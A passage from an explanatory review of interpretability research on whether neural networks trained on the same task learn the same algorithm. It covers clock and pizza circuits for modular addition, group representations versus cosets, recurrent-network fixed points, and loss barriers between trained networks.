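The last step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main run used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores about 1.4.

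Nanda and colleagues tested this description in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores (one for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c*). When they replaced the scores with that sum, the loss on unseen questions fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the part that the description leaves out was making the network's predictions slightly worse. When they removed the ten matching directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

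*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The model learned to add numbers shown as pictures, using the same trigonometric identities as this transformer.

### Each seed settles on its own frequencies

The other four runs also added by rotation, but at different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31; the second used 40, 44 and 53; the third used 31, 45, 49 and 52; and the fourth used 17, 32, 42 and 51. In each of them, removing the run's own frequencies from the output scores raised the loss to 6.5 or more, while removing all other frequencies reduced it. Of the ten pairs among the five runs, seven share no frequency and three share one.

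That is about what chance would produce. Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* give the same cosine, so there are only 56 different ones. If two runs each pick five at random, they share 5 × 5 / 56 = 0.45 on average. The probability that they share none is

(51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) ≈ 0.61.

The ten pairs of runs shared 3 frequencies in total. If each of the five runs had picked as many frequencies as it used, but at random, the expected total would have been 2.8.

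A researcher who compared the frequencies or weights of two of these runs would therefore usually conclude that they contain different circuits. Aligning the activations would not help. Sines and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the numbers from 0 to 112, so no linear map can turn one run's circles into the other's. Even CCA, which ignores every invertible linear change of coordinates, would give a score of 0 to two embeddings with no shared frequency.

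### Relabelling the numbers

The frequencies are still exactly related. Suppose we replace every number *x* by *ux*, where *u* is a fixed whole number between 1 and 112, again taking the remainder after division by 113. Because 113 is prime, different numbers stay different, so the replacement can be undone. It also preserves addition, since *a* + *b* = *c* on the dial exactly when *ua* + *ub* = *uc*. A relabelling like this, which preserves the relation between questions and correct answers, is a symmetry of the task.

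Let *s*(*a*, *b*, *c*) be the score that a trained network gives to the answer *c*. We can build a second network by rearranging the rows of the embedding and the output matrix, so that each number *x* uses the weights that used to belong to *ux*. Its scores are

*s*ᵤ(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *s*(*ua*, *ub*, *uc*).

If the first network is right on every question, so is the second. Where the first computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), the second computes cos(2π*ku*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), so frequency *k* has become frequency *ku*. With *u* = 3, the main run's frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 become 42, 8, 10, 13 and 43. (For example, 3 × 35 = 105, which gives the same cosine as 113 − 105 = 8.)

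Relabelling changes the scores, so it is not a gauge freedom. For the question 3 + 5, with all five frequencies weighted equally, both networks give the correct answer, 8, a score of 5. But the wrong answer 9 scores −2.0 in the original network and 1.1 in the relabelled one. Both networks score the correct answer highest, but they score the other answers differently. Their average loss over all 12,769 questions is the same, because relabelling only shuffles the questions.

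Real training runs also differ in this way. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks trained on addition with *p* = 31 that differed only in their starting weights, and found a correlation of only 0.446 between their output scores. Two networks that followed the rotation method perfectly would have a correlation of 0 if they shared no frequency and 1 if they used the same frequencies with the same weights. With *p* = 31 there are only 15 possible frequencies, so some overlap is likely.

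McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare individual neurons by relabelling their inputs. For each neuron, they find the step between numbers that are neighbours on its circle, which is 8 for frequency 14 when *p* = 113, and list the numbers in that order. Every neuron then has frequency 1. They compared three neurons trained with *p* = 59, one from a plain network without attention and two from transformers with different attention designs. Other researchers had interpreted the two transformers as running different algorithms. After relabelling, all three neurons responded in qualitatively the same way.

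The symmetry also explains why the frequencies look random. Random starting weights and a random choice of training questions treat all 113 numbers alike. For every run that ends with frequency 14, there is an equally likely relabelled run that ends with 42. So each of the 56 frequencies must be equally likely, whatever process picks them, which is enough to give the average overlap of 0.45. The probability of 0.61 also assumes that a run's frequencies do not influence one another.

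Relabelling has two limits as an explanation. First, it changes all of a network's frequencies at once, so it can turn any single frequency into any other, but not any set of five into any other set. There are 3,819,816 sets of five and only 56 distinct relabellings. Two runs are therefore very unlikely to be relabelled copies of each other, and the claim that they use the same method depends on the steps they share. Second, when *p* is not prime, relabelling cannot turn every frequency into every other. On a dial with 66 places, frequency 11 sends all the numbers to just six points on the circle, while frequency 1 keeps all 66 apart.

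### How many frequencies does a network need?

The number of frequencies also varies between runs, and more between designs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network adds equally weighted cosines of random frequencies, the number it needs for a comfortable lead over wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of *p*. For *p* = 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of at least 0.4 over every other answer at least half the time, while a single frequency gives a lead of 0.0015. This fits the three to five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformers.

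Some designs use every frequency, which removes this form of indexing variation. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network with one hidden layer and 512 neurons used all 11 frequencies available for *p* = 23, with each neuron devoted to one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that neurons spread evenly over all frequencies in two-layer networks trained on every possible pair of inputs. Two such runs can still differ in which neuron carries which frequency, but this is mostly a difference in neuron order, which is gauge freedom. McCracken and colleagues report that adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer makes such networks use far fewer frequencies.

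A larger family of frequencies may also make networks grok sooner. Schiffman argues that after memorisation, weight decay spreads weight over all the equivalent frequencies, and that each one adds to the correct answer's lead. The delay between memorising and generalising should then shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*p* when *p* is large. Schiffman's experiments, with 12 seeds per setting, closely matched this prediction. Networks with *p* = 17 or less had not grokked after 50,000 steps.

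### From dials to other groups

Addition on a dial is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs to give another element and in which every element can be undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues generalised the rotation method to all finite groups using representations. A representation assigns each element *x* a matrix *ρ*(*x*) so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination, *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*). In their account, a network looks up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*), and scores each answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the element that undoes *c*. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*, because the product is then the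 identity matrix.

On a dial, *ρ*(*x*) is a rotation by 2π*kx*/*p* and the trace is 2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), so each frequency is a separate representation. S₅ has six useful representations that cannot be split into smaller ones. The simplest, called sign, assigns +1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The other five use matrices with four, five or six rows, and include standard and its variant, standard-sign.

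Chughtai and colleagues trained plain networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each. The three steps were the same throughout. In the plain networks, the representations that each run had chosen explained more than 99% of the embeddings for every group, averaged over seeds. Removing those representations made the networks worse than random guessing. The choice itself varied, as the transformer runs on four of the groups show:

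| Group | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with *p* = 113 | 16, 30, 56 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 11, 12, 18 |
| S₅, all 120 reorderings of five objects | sign, standard-sign | sign, standard-sign | sign, standard | sign, standard |
| A₅, the 60 reorderings made of an even number of swaps | 3d-a, 3d-b | 3d-a, 3d-b | 3d-a, 3d-b, 5d-a | standard |
| S₆, all 720 reorderings of six objects | 5d-b | sign, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b | sign, 5d-b |

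(Names such as 3d-a include the matrix size. The third run on A₅ had not fully solved the task and had a loss of 0.195 on unseen questions.) The plain networks had fewer weights than the transformers but used more representations, with 10 to 15 frequencies for *p* = 113.

In 50 plain networks trained on S₅, the sign and standard representations appeared most often, and most runs used two representations. Standard-sign and the two five-row representations also appeared regularly, but no run learned the six-row one. Matrix size does not fully explain these frequencies. The networks learned standard more often than standard-sign, even though the two have matrices of equal size and standard-sign gives better performance for the same total weight.

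The S₅ results differ from the dial results because no symmetry of the task makes the representations of S₅ interchangeable. The only relabellings of S₅ that preserve how reorderings combine are renamings of the five objects, and these leave every representation unchanged. Training can therefore favour some representations over others, and it does. The sign representation turned up in nearly every run, so a single network is a better guide to S₅ than to the dial. It is still not a good guide to the whole family, since Chughtai and colleagues' main network contained only two of the six possible circuits.

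Their account of what the family consists of is disputed. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks trained on S₅. They found neurons that sort reorderings into classes called cosets, for example by which object ends up in a given position. Apart from sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. The coset account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should not hurt the networks, and the replacement cut the average loss from about 0.000002 to less than 0.000000000001. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

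The dispute affects what counts as the same circuit. Stander and colleagues found neurons in different runs that sorted reorderings by the same type of class but matched different representations. Under the matrix account these runs have different circuits, while under the coset account they have the same one. So researchers need to describe a family of circuits correctly before they can say that two networks use different members of it.

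### A test for indexing variation

Suppose two networks, A and B, solve the same task but look different inside. The difference is gauge freedom if some change to A's weights turns its layout into B's while leaving A's output the same on every input. It is indexing variation if no such change exists, but a single description with a blank in it, such as "adds by rotation at frequencies ___", fits both networks. Each network's value for the blank must predict which ablations damage that network. If the description fits one network but no value makes it fit the other, the two are running different algorithms, at least at that level of detail.

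The test works only if the description of the algorithm is specific enough to be false of some networks. "Computes the answer somehow" fits every network, so it would make every difference look like indexing variation. The rotation description is specific enough because it predicts that removing a few frequencies will ruin the network's accuracy, while removing the other fifty or so will do no harm. Grokking research includes a network it doesn't fit. A network that has only memorised its training questions gives the same answers to them as one that adds by rotation, but the rotation description doesn't fit it at any frequency, and it gets most unseen questions wrong.

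| Difference between the two networks | Can a change of weights remove it without affecting any output? | Does one description with a blank fit both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same heads in a different order within a layer | Yes | Yes | Gauge freedom |
| Rotation at frequency 14 or at frequency 42 | No | Yes, with a blank for the frequency | Indexing variation |
| The same function in layer 2 or in layer 3 | Usually not | Yes, with a blank for the layer | Indexing variation |
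| Memorised answers or rotation | No | No | Different algorithms |

Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the network's output, so two runs may have exactly the same circuit even if head 3 performs a function in one run and head 9 of the same layer performs it in the other.

Moving a head to another layer, by contrast, usually changes the output, because layers run in sequence, so it is not gauge freedom. A head moved from layer 2 to layer 3 can now read what the neurons of layer 2 write, but those neurons and the other heads in layer 3 can no longer read what it writes. If the head doesn't use anything written in between, and nothing in between uses its output, the move changes the output only slightly, through normalisation. By the test, the difference then counts as gauge freedom for practical purposes, though not exactly.

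The two heads of an induction circuit might sit in layers 2 and 5 in one run, and in layers 3 and 6 in another. Both runs fit the description "a head in layer ___ records the previous token, and a head in a later layer ___ reads the record". A model with 12 layers has 66 ways to fill those blanks. Unlike the frequencies of a prime dial, these choices are not interchangeable, because a head in an early layer has more layers after it that can use its output, so some positions should be much more common than others across seeds. The order of the two heads should carry over to the next run, but their layer numbers may carry over only approximately. If the recording head came after the reading head, the description would not fit, and the network would have to continue repeated text by some other method.

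## Do networks trained on the same task learn different algorithms?

The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition all added by rotation, and the runs differed only in their frequencies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that closely related networks solve the same task with a different algorithm. Two papers from 2025 argue in response that the supposed alternatives are one algorithm. Most of the measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is largely over how closely two computations must match to count as the same.

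### How the clock and the pizza add

Zhong and colleagues call the rotation method the clock and their new method the pizza. Both start by placing the two input numbers on a circle. The clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other. The pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which needs only addition.

A 12-hour dial shows why the midpoint is useful. The sums 2 + 3, 1 + 4, 12 + 5 and 10 + 7 all come to 5. The midpoints of these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre of the dial, from halfway between 2 and 3 to halfway between 8 and 9. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the line nearest to a pair's midpoint gives the answer.

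The angle of the midpoint is half the total angle, so the network has to double it. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The two expressions agree exactly at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, but at 22.5 degrees the first is 0.54 and the second is 0.71. ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

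For frequency *k* on a dial with *p* places, the two methods give the answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour dial, this distance is 0.97 for 2 and 3, only 0.26 for 12 and 5, and zero for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so they can't be used to tell apart the correct answers, 8 and 10. A network that uses the pizza algorithm therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

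### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Attention heads can multiply, because their attention weights depend on the input and scale the vectors that the heads move. Zhong and colleagues controlled this with an adjustable "attention rate" in their transformers. The heads work normally at a rate of 1, while at 0 every head gives each token the same fixed weight, so attention cannot multiply one input by another. They used *p* = 59 and examined one network at each of these two rates in detail.

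One of the paper's two measures, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the responses should be identical. The measure was 0.99 for the network with fixed attention and 0.33 for the one with normal attention.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference *a* − *b*. It is the average spread of that score among questions with the same difference, divided by its spread over all questions. A low value suggests the pizza algorithm. The two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.

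An ablation that kept only the embedding directions forming a single circle gave stronger evidence. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of questions right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The accuracy of the network with normal attention did not depend on *a* − *b*. With three circles, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4% and the normal one 100%. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores after the ablation, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

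To map where each algorithm appears, they trained many more transformers with random attention rates and, in some experiments, random widths. The paper reports the computing time, 226 days on a single graphics processor, but not the total number of networks. Networks with low attention rates learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp change between them. The change came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may have combined the two algorithms.

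These experiments mostly varied the training setup, so they provide less evidence about what happens when only the seed changes. The most relevant result is a transformer of width 1,024 with normal attention that used the pizza algorithm, found "after several tries". The paper does not report how many tries there were or what the other runs learned. The result suggests that the seed can determine which algorithm a network learns, but gives no estimate of how often it does.

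The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed the paper's threshold for a circle, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The threshold was strict, so some of the other networks may have had nearly circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

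### One template for every network

McCracken and colleagues reply that all these networks run one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies to a dial whose size is a product of whole numbers with no common factor. On a dial with 15 places, for example, only 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 (2, 5, 8, 11 and 14) form a coset. A network could therefore find the answer's coset for each divisor, then pick the one number they share.

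A dial with a prime number of places has no useful divisors, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. With 59 places, 0 is next to 7 and 52 at frequency 17, and next to 20 and 39 at frequency 3. Suppose one group of neurons responds to answers within two steps of 0 at frequency 17 (45, 52, 0, 7 and 14), and another group responds to answers within two steps of 0 at frequency 3 (19, 39, 0, 20 and 40). Only 0 is in both sets. Real neurons respond to much wider arcs, so networks need several frequencies.

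McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer ReLU neuron whose input is a simple wave in *a* plus a simple wave in *b* fires only on an approximate coset. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. On a dial with 66 places, which does have exact cosets, networks of every design favoured frequencies that produce them, a preference the rotation description gives no reason to expect. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that fit no exact coset.

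An abstract algorithm in this sense is a template that leaves the details open. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a graph-exploration method that programmers can implement with different data structures. They describe the clock and the pizza as very different circuits and claim only that both carry out the same template.

### The shape of a representation

The reply *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all five from that paper, drops this concession. It argues that the clock and pizza networks have equivalent representations, and that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise in practice.

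Their argument starts from the input to a single neuron of frequency *k*, before ReLU. They write it as

cos(*A* + *φ*) + cos(*B* + *ψ*),

where *A* = 2π*ka*/*p* and *B* = 2π*kb*/*p* are the angles of the two numbers, and *φ* and *ψ* are fixed shifts for that neuron. If the two shifts are equal, the expression becomes

(cos *A* + cos *B*) cos *φ* − (sin *A* + sin *B*) sin *φ*.

Every neuron of that frequency then depends on only two quantities, cos *A* + cos *B* and sin *A* + sin *B*, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If we plot the neurons' inputs for all 59 × 59 questions, the points form a flat disc. If *φ* and *ψ* vary independently, the neurons depend on four quantities and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock would need a circle, which neither case produces.

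Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. Both networks had the disc, including the supposed clock.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs, according to their appendix (the main text gives 703 as the total). For every neuron, they recorded which question activated it most, because that question falls at *a* = *b* when the shifts are equal. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. Fixed-attention and normal-attention transformers were between 0.018 and 0.034 apart, depending on the version of the measurement. Both were at least 0.17 from a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by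 side. That network formed a torus. They separately counted the holes in the plotted shapes, over 100 seeds per model, and also found mostly discs in the first layer of both kinds of transformer.

This is good evidence that the inputs to the neurons are alike, but not that the outputs are, and some of the paper's own results suggest otherwise. The two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, compared with 0.97 to 1.35 for the other pairs of designs. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that they are "very close to each other under all metrics". The gap on distance irrelevance was smaller, at 0.21. The paper is right that neither measure separates every pair of networks, and it attributes much of the spread to how much each network's shifts *φ* and *ψ* differ.

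The published clock network is also harder to explain with a disc. The signal is weak near the centre of a disc, so accuracy on a single circle should drop for nearly opposite numbers, but in that network it did not, possibly because the last 1% of the variance matters there. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in transformers with normal attention respond partly to the sum *a* + *b* itself, as a clock would. The wave-fitting test by McCracken and colleagues suggests that networks don't need this component to get the right answers, but accuracy does not show whether removing it would make the scores depend on *a* − *b*.

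### What counts as the same algorithm?

Zhong and colleagues treat two algorithms as different if they need different nonlinear operations and produce different patterns of scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as the same if their representations have the same shape, or if one shape is a linear projection of the other. McCracken and colleagues require only that they share a template. Whether two networks count as having learned the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description. This is easier to see with a third kind of network, the one that receives its embeddings side by side.

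| What has to match | Fixed and normal attention | Normal attention and side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The frequencies | Usually different, as they are between seeds | Usually different |
| How the scores depend on *a* − *b* | Different at the extremes, with much overlap | Mostly different |
| The shape of the neurons' inputs | The same (disc) | Different (disc and torus) |
| The template of overlapping approximate cosets | The same | The same |

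The broadest descriptions have a different problem, which is that they rule out too little. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all the networks compute the same map, from a torus (the pair of input angles) to a circle (the angle of the answer). But that map is just modular addition written in terms of angles, so it fits any network that places its inputs on circles and gets the right answers. The approximate-coset template is more informative, because there is no reason to expect a network that had only memorised its training answers to fit it.

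The most useful description for predicting a new run is the most detailed one that still holds across runs. In these one-layer transformers, that seems to be the disc. A claim about the disc would carry over to most new runs, but a claim that scores are independent of *a* − *b* might not.

### Matrices or cosets?

Researchers have a similar dispute over networks trained to combine reorderings of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks multiply matrices, while Stander and colleagues argued that they sort reorderings into cosets. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict many of the same measurements.

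A neuron that detects whether object 1 ends up in position 3 picks out a coset of 24 of the 120 reorderings. Its output is one entry in the 5 × 5 table of ones and zeros that records where each object goes. That table splits into a constant part and the standard representation, one of the six that Chughtai and colleagues looked for. A network made entirely of such detectors would have the standard representation throughout its weights without multiplying two matrices.

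So the fact that a few representations explain nearly all of the embeddings doesn't settle the matter. The absolute-value test by Stander and colleagues is better evidence, and it favours the coset account.

Approximate cosets could unify the accounts, since an exact coset is a special case of an approximate one. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn approximate coset circuits. They consider this compatible with Stander and colleagues' finding, but reject the matrix account as a universal one. The conjecture is plausible, but their own experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues for reorderings. They acknowledge that they did not test the many groups in between. Testing these would require defining which elements of a group count as neighbours, which is obvious on a dial but not in general.

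### Fixed points in recurrent networks

The addition networks process each question in one pass, but recurrent networks work in steps, so researchers can also compare how their memory changes from one step to the next. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 seeds for each of 96 configurations, which combined four designs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty.

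In one task, the network had to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels, which gives eight possible combinations. A typical network stored each combination as a stable fixed point, a memory state that does not change until a new signal arrives. These eight points were arranged like the corners of a cube, and unstable fixed points between them sent the memory towards one corner or another.

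The researchers compared the networks' geometry using a version of CCA that first drops directions with little variance. To compare the layout of fixed points, they drew a graph for each network, with edges recording how often the memory moved from one fixed point to another after a small push, over 100 trials for each point. The geometry clustered by architecture and activation function, but the layouts were very similar across all the networks.

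The geometry scores may partly reflect the activation function rather than what the network learned. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks (tanh is a smooth activation function that levels off at −1 and 1). CCA allows any linear change of coordinates, so a better alignment would not remove this gap, but the gap had little to do with how the networks solved the task.

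The evidence for a shared layout has limits too. The method could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number, which are the ones most likely to have found a different solution. These made up fewer than 10% of the networks in the memory task. In the task of adding up a signal, the layouts did cluster by activation function. All the designs used much the same strategy, but the simplest kept the running total along one direction of its memory, while the more elaborate ones spread it over many.

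### Same rhythm, different switch

The 2019 experiments mainly compared designs. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 neurons each, changing only the seed. A brief pulse set which of four rhythms the network had to produce, which were theta (4–7 cycles a second), alpha (8–13), beta (14–29) and gamma (30–50). The training loss depended only on the average activity of all the neurons, so each network could produce the rhythm in any way that gave the right average. Each neuron also learned its own time constant, which sets how quickly it responds.

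Some findings recurred in every run or nearly every run. Many neurons took part in theta, while a small group of fast neurons carried gamma. The correlation between a neuron's time constant and the strength of its gamma rhythm averaged −0.82 (standard deviation 0.06). When the researchers froze the fastest 10% of neurons at their average activity, beta and gamma almost disappeared (median remaining power 0.00). Freezing the slowest 10% left 96% of gamma power.

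Other features varied. The overlap between the neurons used for beta and gamma ranged from a correlation of 0.46 in one network to 0.92 in another. The switch from alpha to beta happened in two ways. In seven runs, the individual neurons stopped oscillating at the alpha rhythm. In the other 13, they kept oscillating at that rhythm but out of step with one another, so their oscillations cancelled out in the average. In one of these runs, the neurons' alpha oscillation nearly doubled in strength while alpha vanished from the output.

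Yamaguti and Nakamura separated the two groups with a cut-off, but the split does not look arbitrary because the values formed two distinct clusters. They warn against drawing conclusions about a mechanism from a single run. However, they analysed the fixed points behind the switch from beta to gamma in only one network, so their warning applies to that analysis too.

### What should a claim of a different algorithm predict?

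Anyone who claims that two networks run different algorithms should be able to name a behaviour or an ablation effect that will differ between them. The difference should remain after the researcher aligns the networks' coordinates and relabels their inputs.

Using different frequencies for arithmetic modulo a prime does not meet this standard, because relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. The clusters that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in the geometry remain after alignment, but they are not enough on their own to predict a difference in behaviour.

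The two example networks of Zhong and colleagues do meet it. When each is cut down to one circle, one network fails at particular differences *a* − *b* and the other does not. Relabelling changes which differences it fails at, but it still fails at some. Rotating the embeddings does not affect gradient symmetricity either, because it preserves the angles between gradients. For the many networks between these extremes, the prediction becomes a matter of degree, and reporting how strongly a network's scores depend on *a* − *b* is more accurate than calling it a clock or a pizza.

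The two ways of switching from alpha to beta should also give different results if we average only a random half of the neurons. The alpha rhythm should reappear in a network that relies on cancellation, because half the neurons will rarely cancel exactly, but stay absent in a network whose neurons have stopped producing alpha. Reordering the neurons would not remove this difference, and Yamaguti and Nakamura's measurements of single neurons make it very likely. A harder test would silence half the neurons inside the network, which would also disturb the signals that keep the rest in rhythm. Yamaguti and Nakamura did silence random groups of neurons, but they measured only the power of the rhythm the network was supposed to produce, so they would not have detected the returning alpha.

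## What decides which solution a training run reaches?

Yamaguti and Nakamura's 20 networks shared a design, a task and a training procedure, yet seven switched rhythm in one way and 13 in another. Only the seed differed, so the outcome must have depended on the starting weights or on random choices during training. Some researchers study this by using the loss to examine whether two trained networks lie in the same region of good solutions or in separate ones. Others follow particular circuits through training and look for something in the starting weights that predicts which circuits will survive.

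### Basins and loss barriers

Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A basin is a region of this space with low loss, in which a path can run from one trained network to another without crossing a region of high loss. The usual test follows the straight line between two networks A and B and computes the loss barrier:

barrier = max over *t* of { *L*((1 − *t*)A + *t*B) − [(1 − *t*)*L*(A) + *t*·*L*(B)] }

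Here *L* is the loss and *t* runs from 0 (network A) to 1 (network B). The term in square brackets is the loss we would expect if it changed evenly from one end to the other. Suppose A has a loss of 0.2 and B a loss of 0.4:

| *t* | Loss on the line | Evenly changing loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
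| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the loss peaks at *t* = 0.75, the barrier is 0.80. Some papers, such as *BUMP* (2026), instead subtract the plain average of the two losses, which would give 0.85 here. That version is meant for networks with nearly equal losses, for which the two definitions agree. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function and differ only in the order of their neurons. The two-neuron network *y* = 2 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) has the weights (1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1), or (0, 1, 1, −1, 1, 2) if we swap its neurons. Halfway along the line between them are the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5, 1.5), which give *y* = 1.5 ReLU(*x*₁). This network outputs 4.5 instead of 5 on the input (3, 1), and 0 instead of 2 on (0, 2), so its average squared error on these two inputs is 2.125.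 The loss is zero at both ends of the line and highest at the midpoint, so the barrier is 2.125.

### How much of the barrier is neuron order?

Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained image networks for a while, copied them, and finished training the copies with the examples in different orders. Copies that had shared enough early training ended up linearly connected, but independent runs usually did not. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that independent runs would also lie in one basin if researchers reordered the neurons of one network to match the other.

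Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth and colleagues, 2023) supported the conjecture for some wide networks. One of its methods, weight matching, looks for the reordering of one network's neurons that minimises the squared distance between the two networks' weights. In the two-neuron example, swapping the neurons back reduces this distance from 12 to 0. Real layers have too many orderings to try them all, so the search may miss a good one, and that alone could explain a remaining barrier.

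Layer width seems to matter as much as neuron order. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that merged networks improve steadily as layers get wider, and eventually perform as well as the originals without any reordering, possibly because wide layers have room for both solutions. Suppose a layer has four neurons, A uses only the first two, and B computes the same function with only the last two. Averaging the networks halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so A's neurons and B's neurons each contribute a quarter of the original output, and the merged network produces half the original scores. In a classifier, the highest score would still be the highest, so the merged network would give the same answers as A and B, but less confidently. Good performance after merging is therefore weak evidence that two networks share a circuit, since A and B use no neurons in common.

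Transformers are harder to match by reordering alone, because attention heads and the residual stream also permit continuous changes of coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) trained vision transformers from four seeds on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and learned an alignment over a wider set of symmetries. This reduced the barrier to zero on both datasets, while matching by weights or activations did not. The method could also align networks of different widths. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity in transformers whose layers contain separate blocks of neurons, called experts, after matching the experts as well.

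Tests now extend to larger models. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) covers vision transformers and GPT-2 models with 12 layers, each with two ways of encoding position. The encoding affects which changes of coordinates an attention head allows.

### Different basins, different strategies

Text classifiers trained in similar ways can end up in different basins. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared models fine-tuned on the same task, meaning that each started as an already trained language model and was then trained further on the task. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). On each task, the models fell into clusters. Models within a cluster were linearly connected, but the line from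 one cluster to another crossed a large barrier.

The clusters also behaved differently on test sentences designed to separate them by strategy. On MNLI, one cluster acted like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. Differences in neuron order probably don't explain these barriers, because the neurons already have a fixed order when fine-tuning starts. Long shared training before fine-tuning was evidently not enough to put every model in one basin, unlike in the results for image networks.

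Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tried to make the link between basins and mechanisms precise. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged. For example, changing the background of an image affects the predictions of a network that relies on the background, but not those of one that recognises animals by shape. They argue that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, the networks use dissimilar mechanisms.

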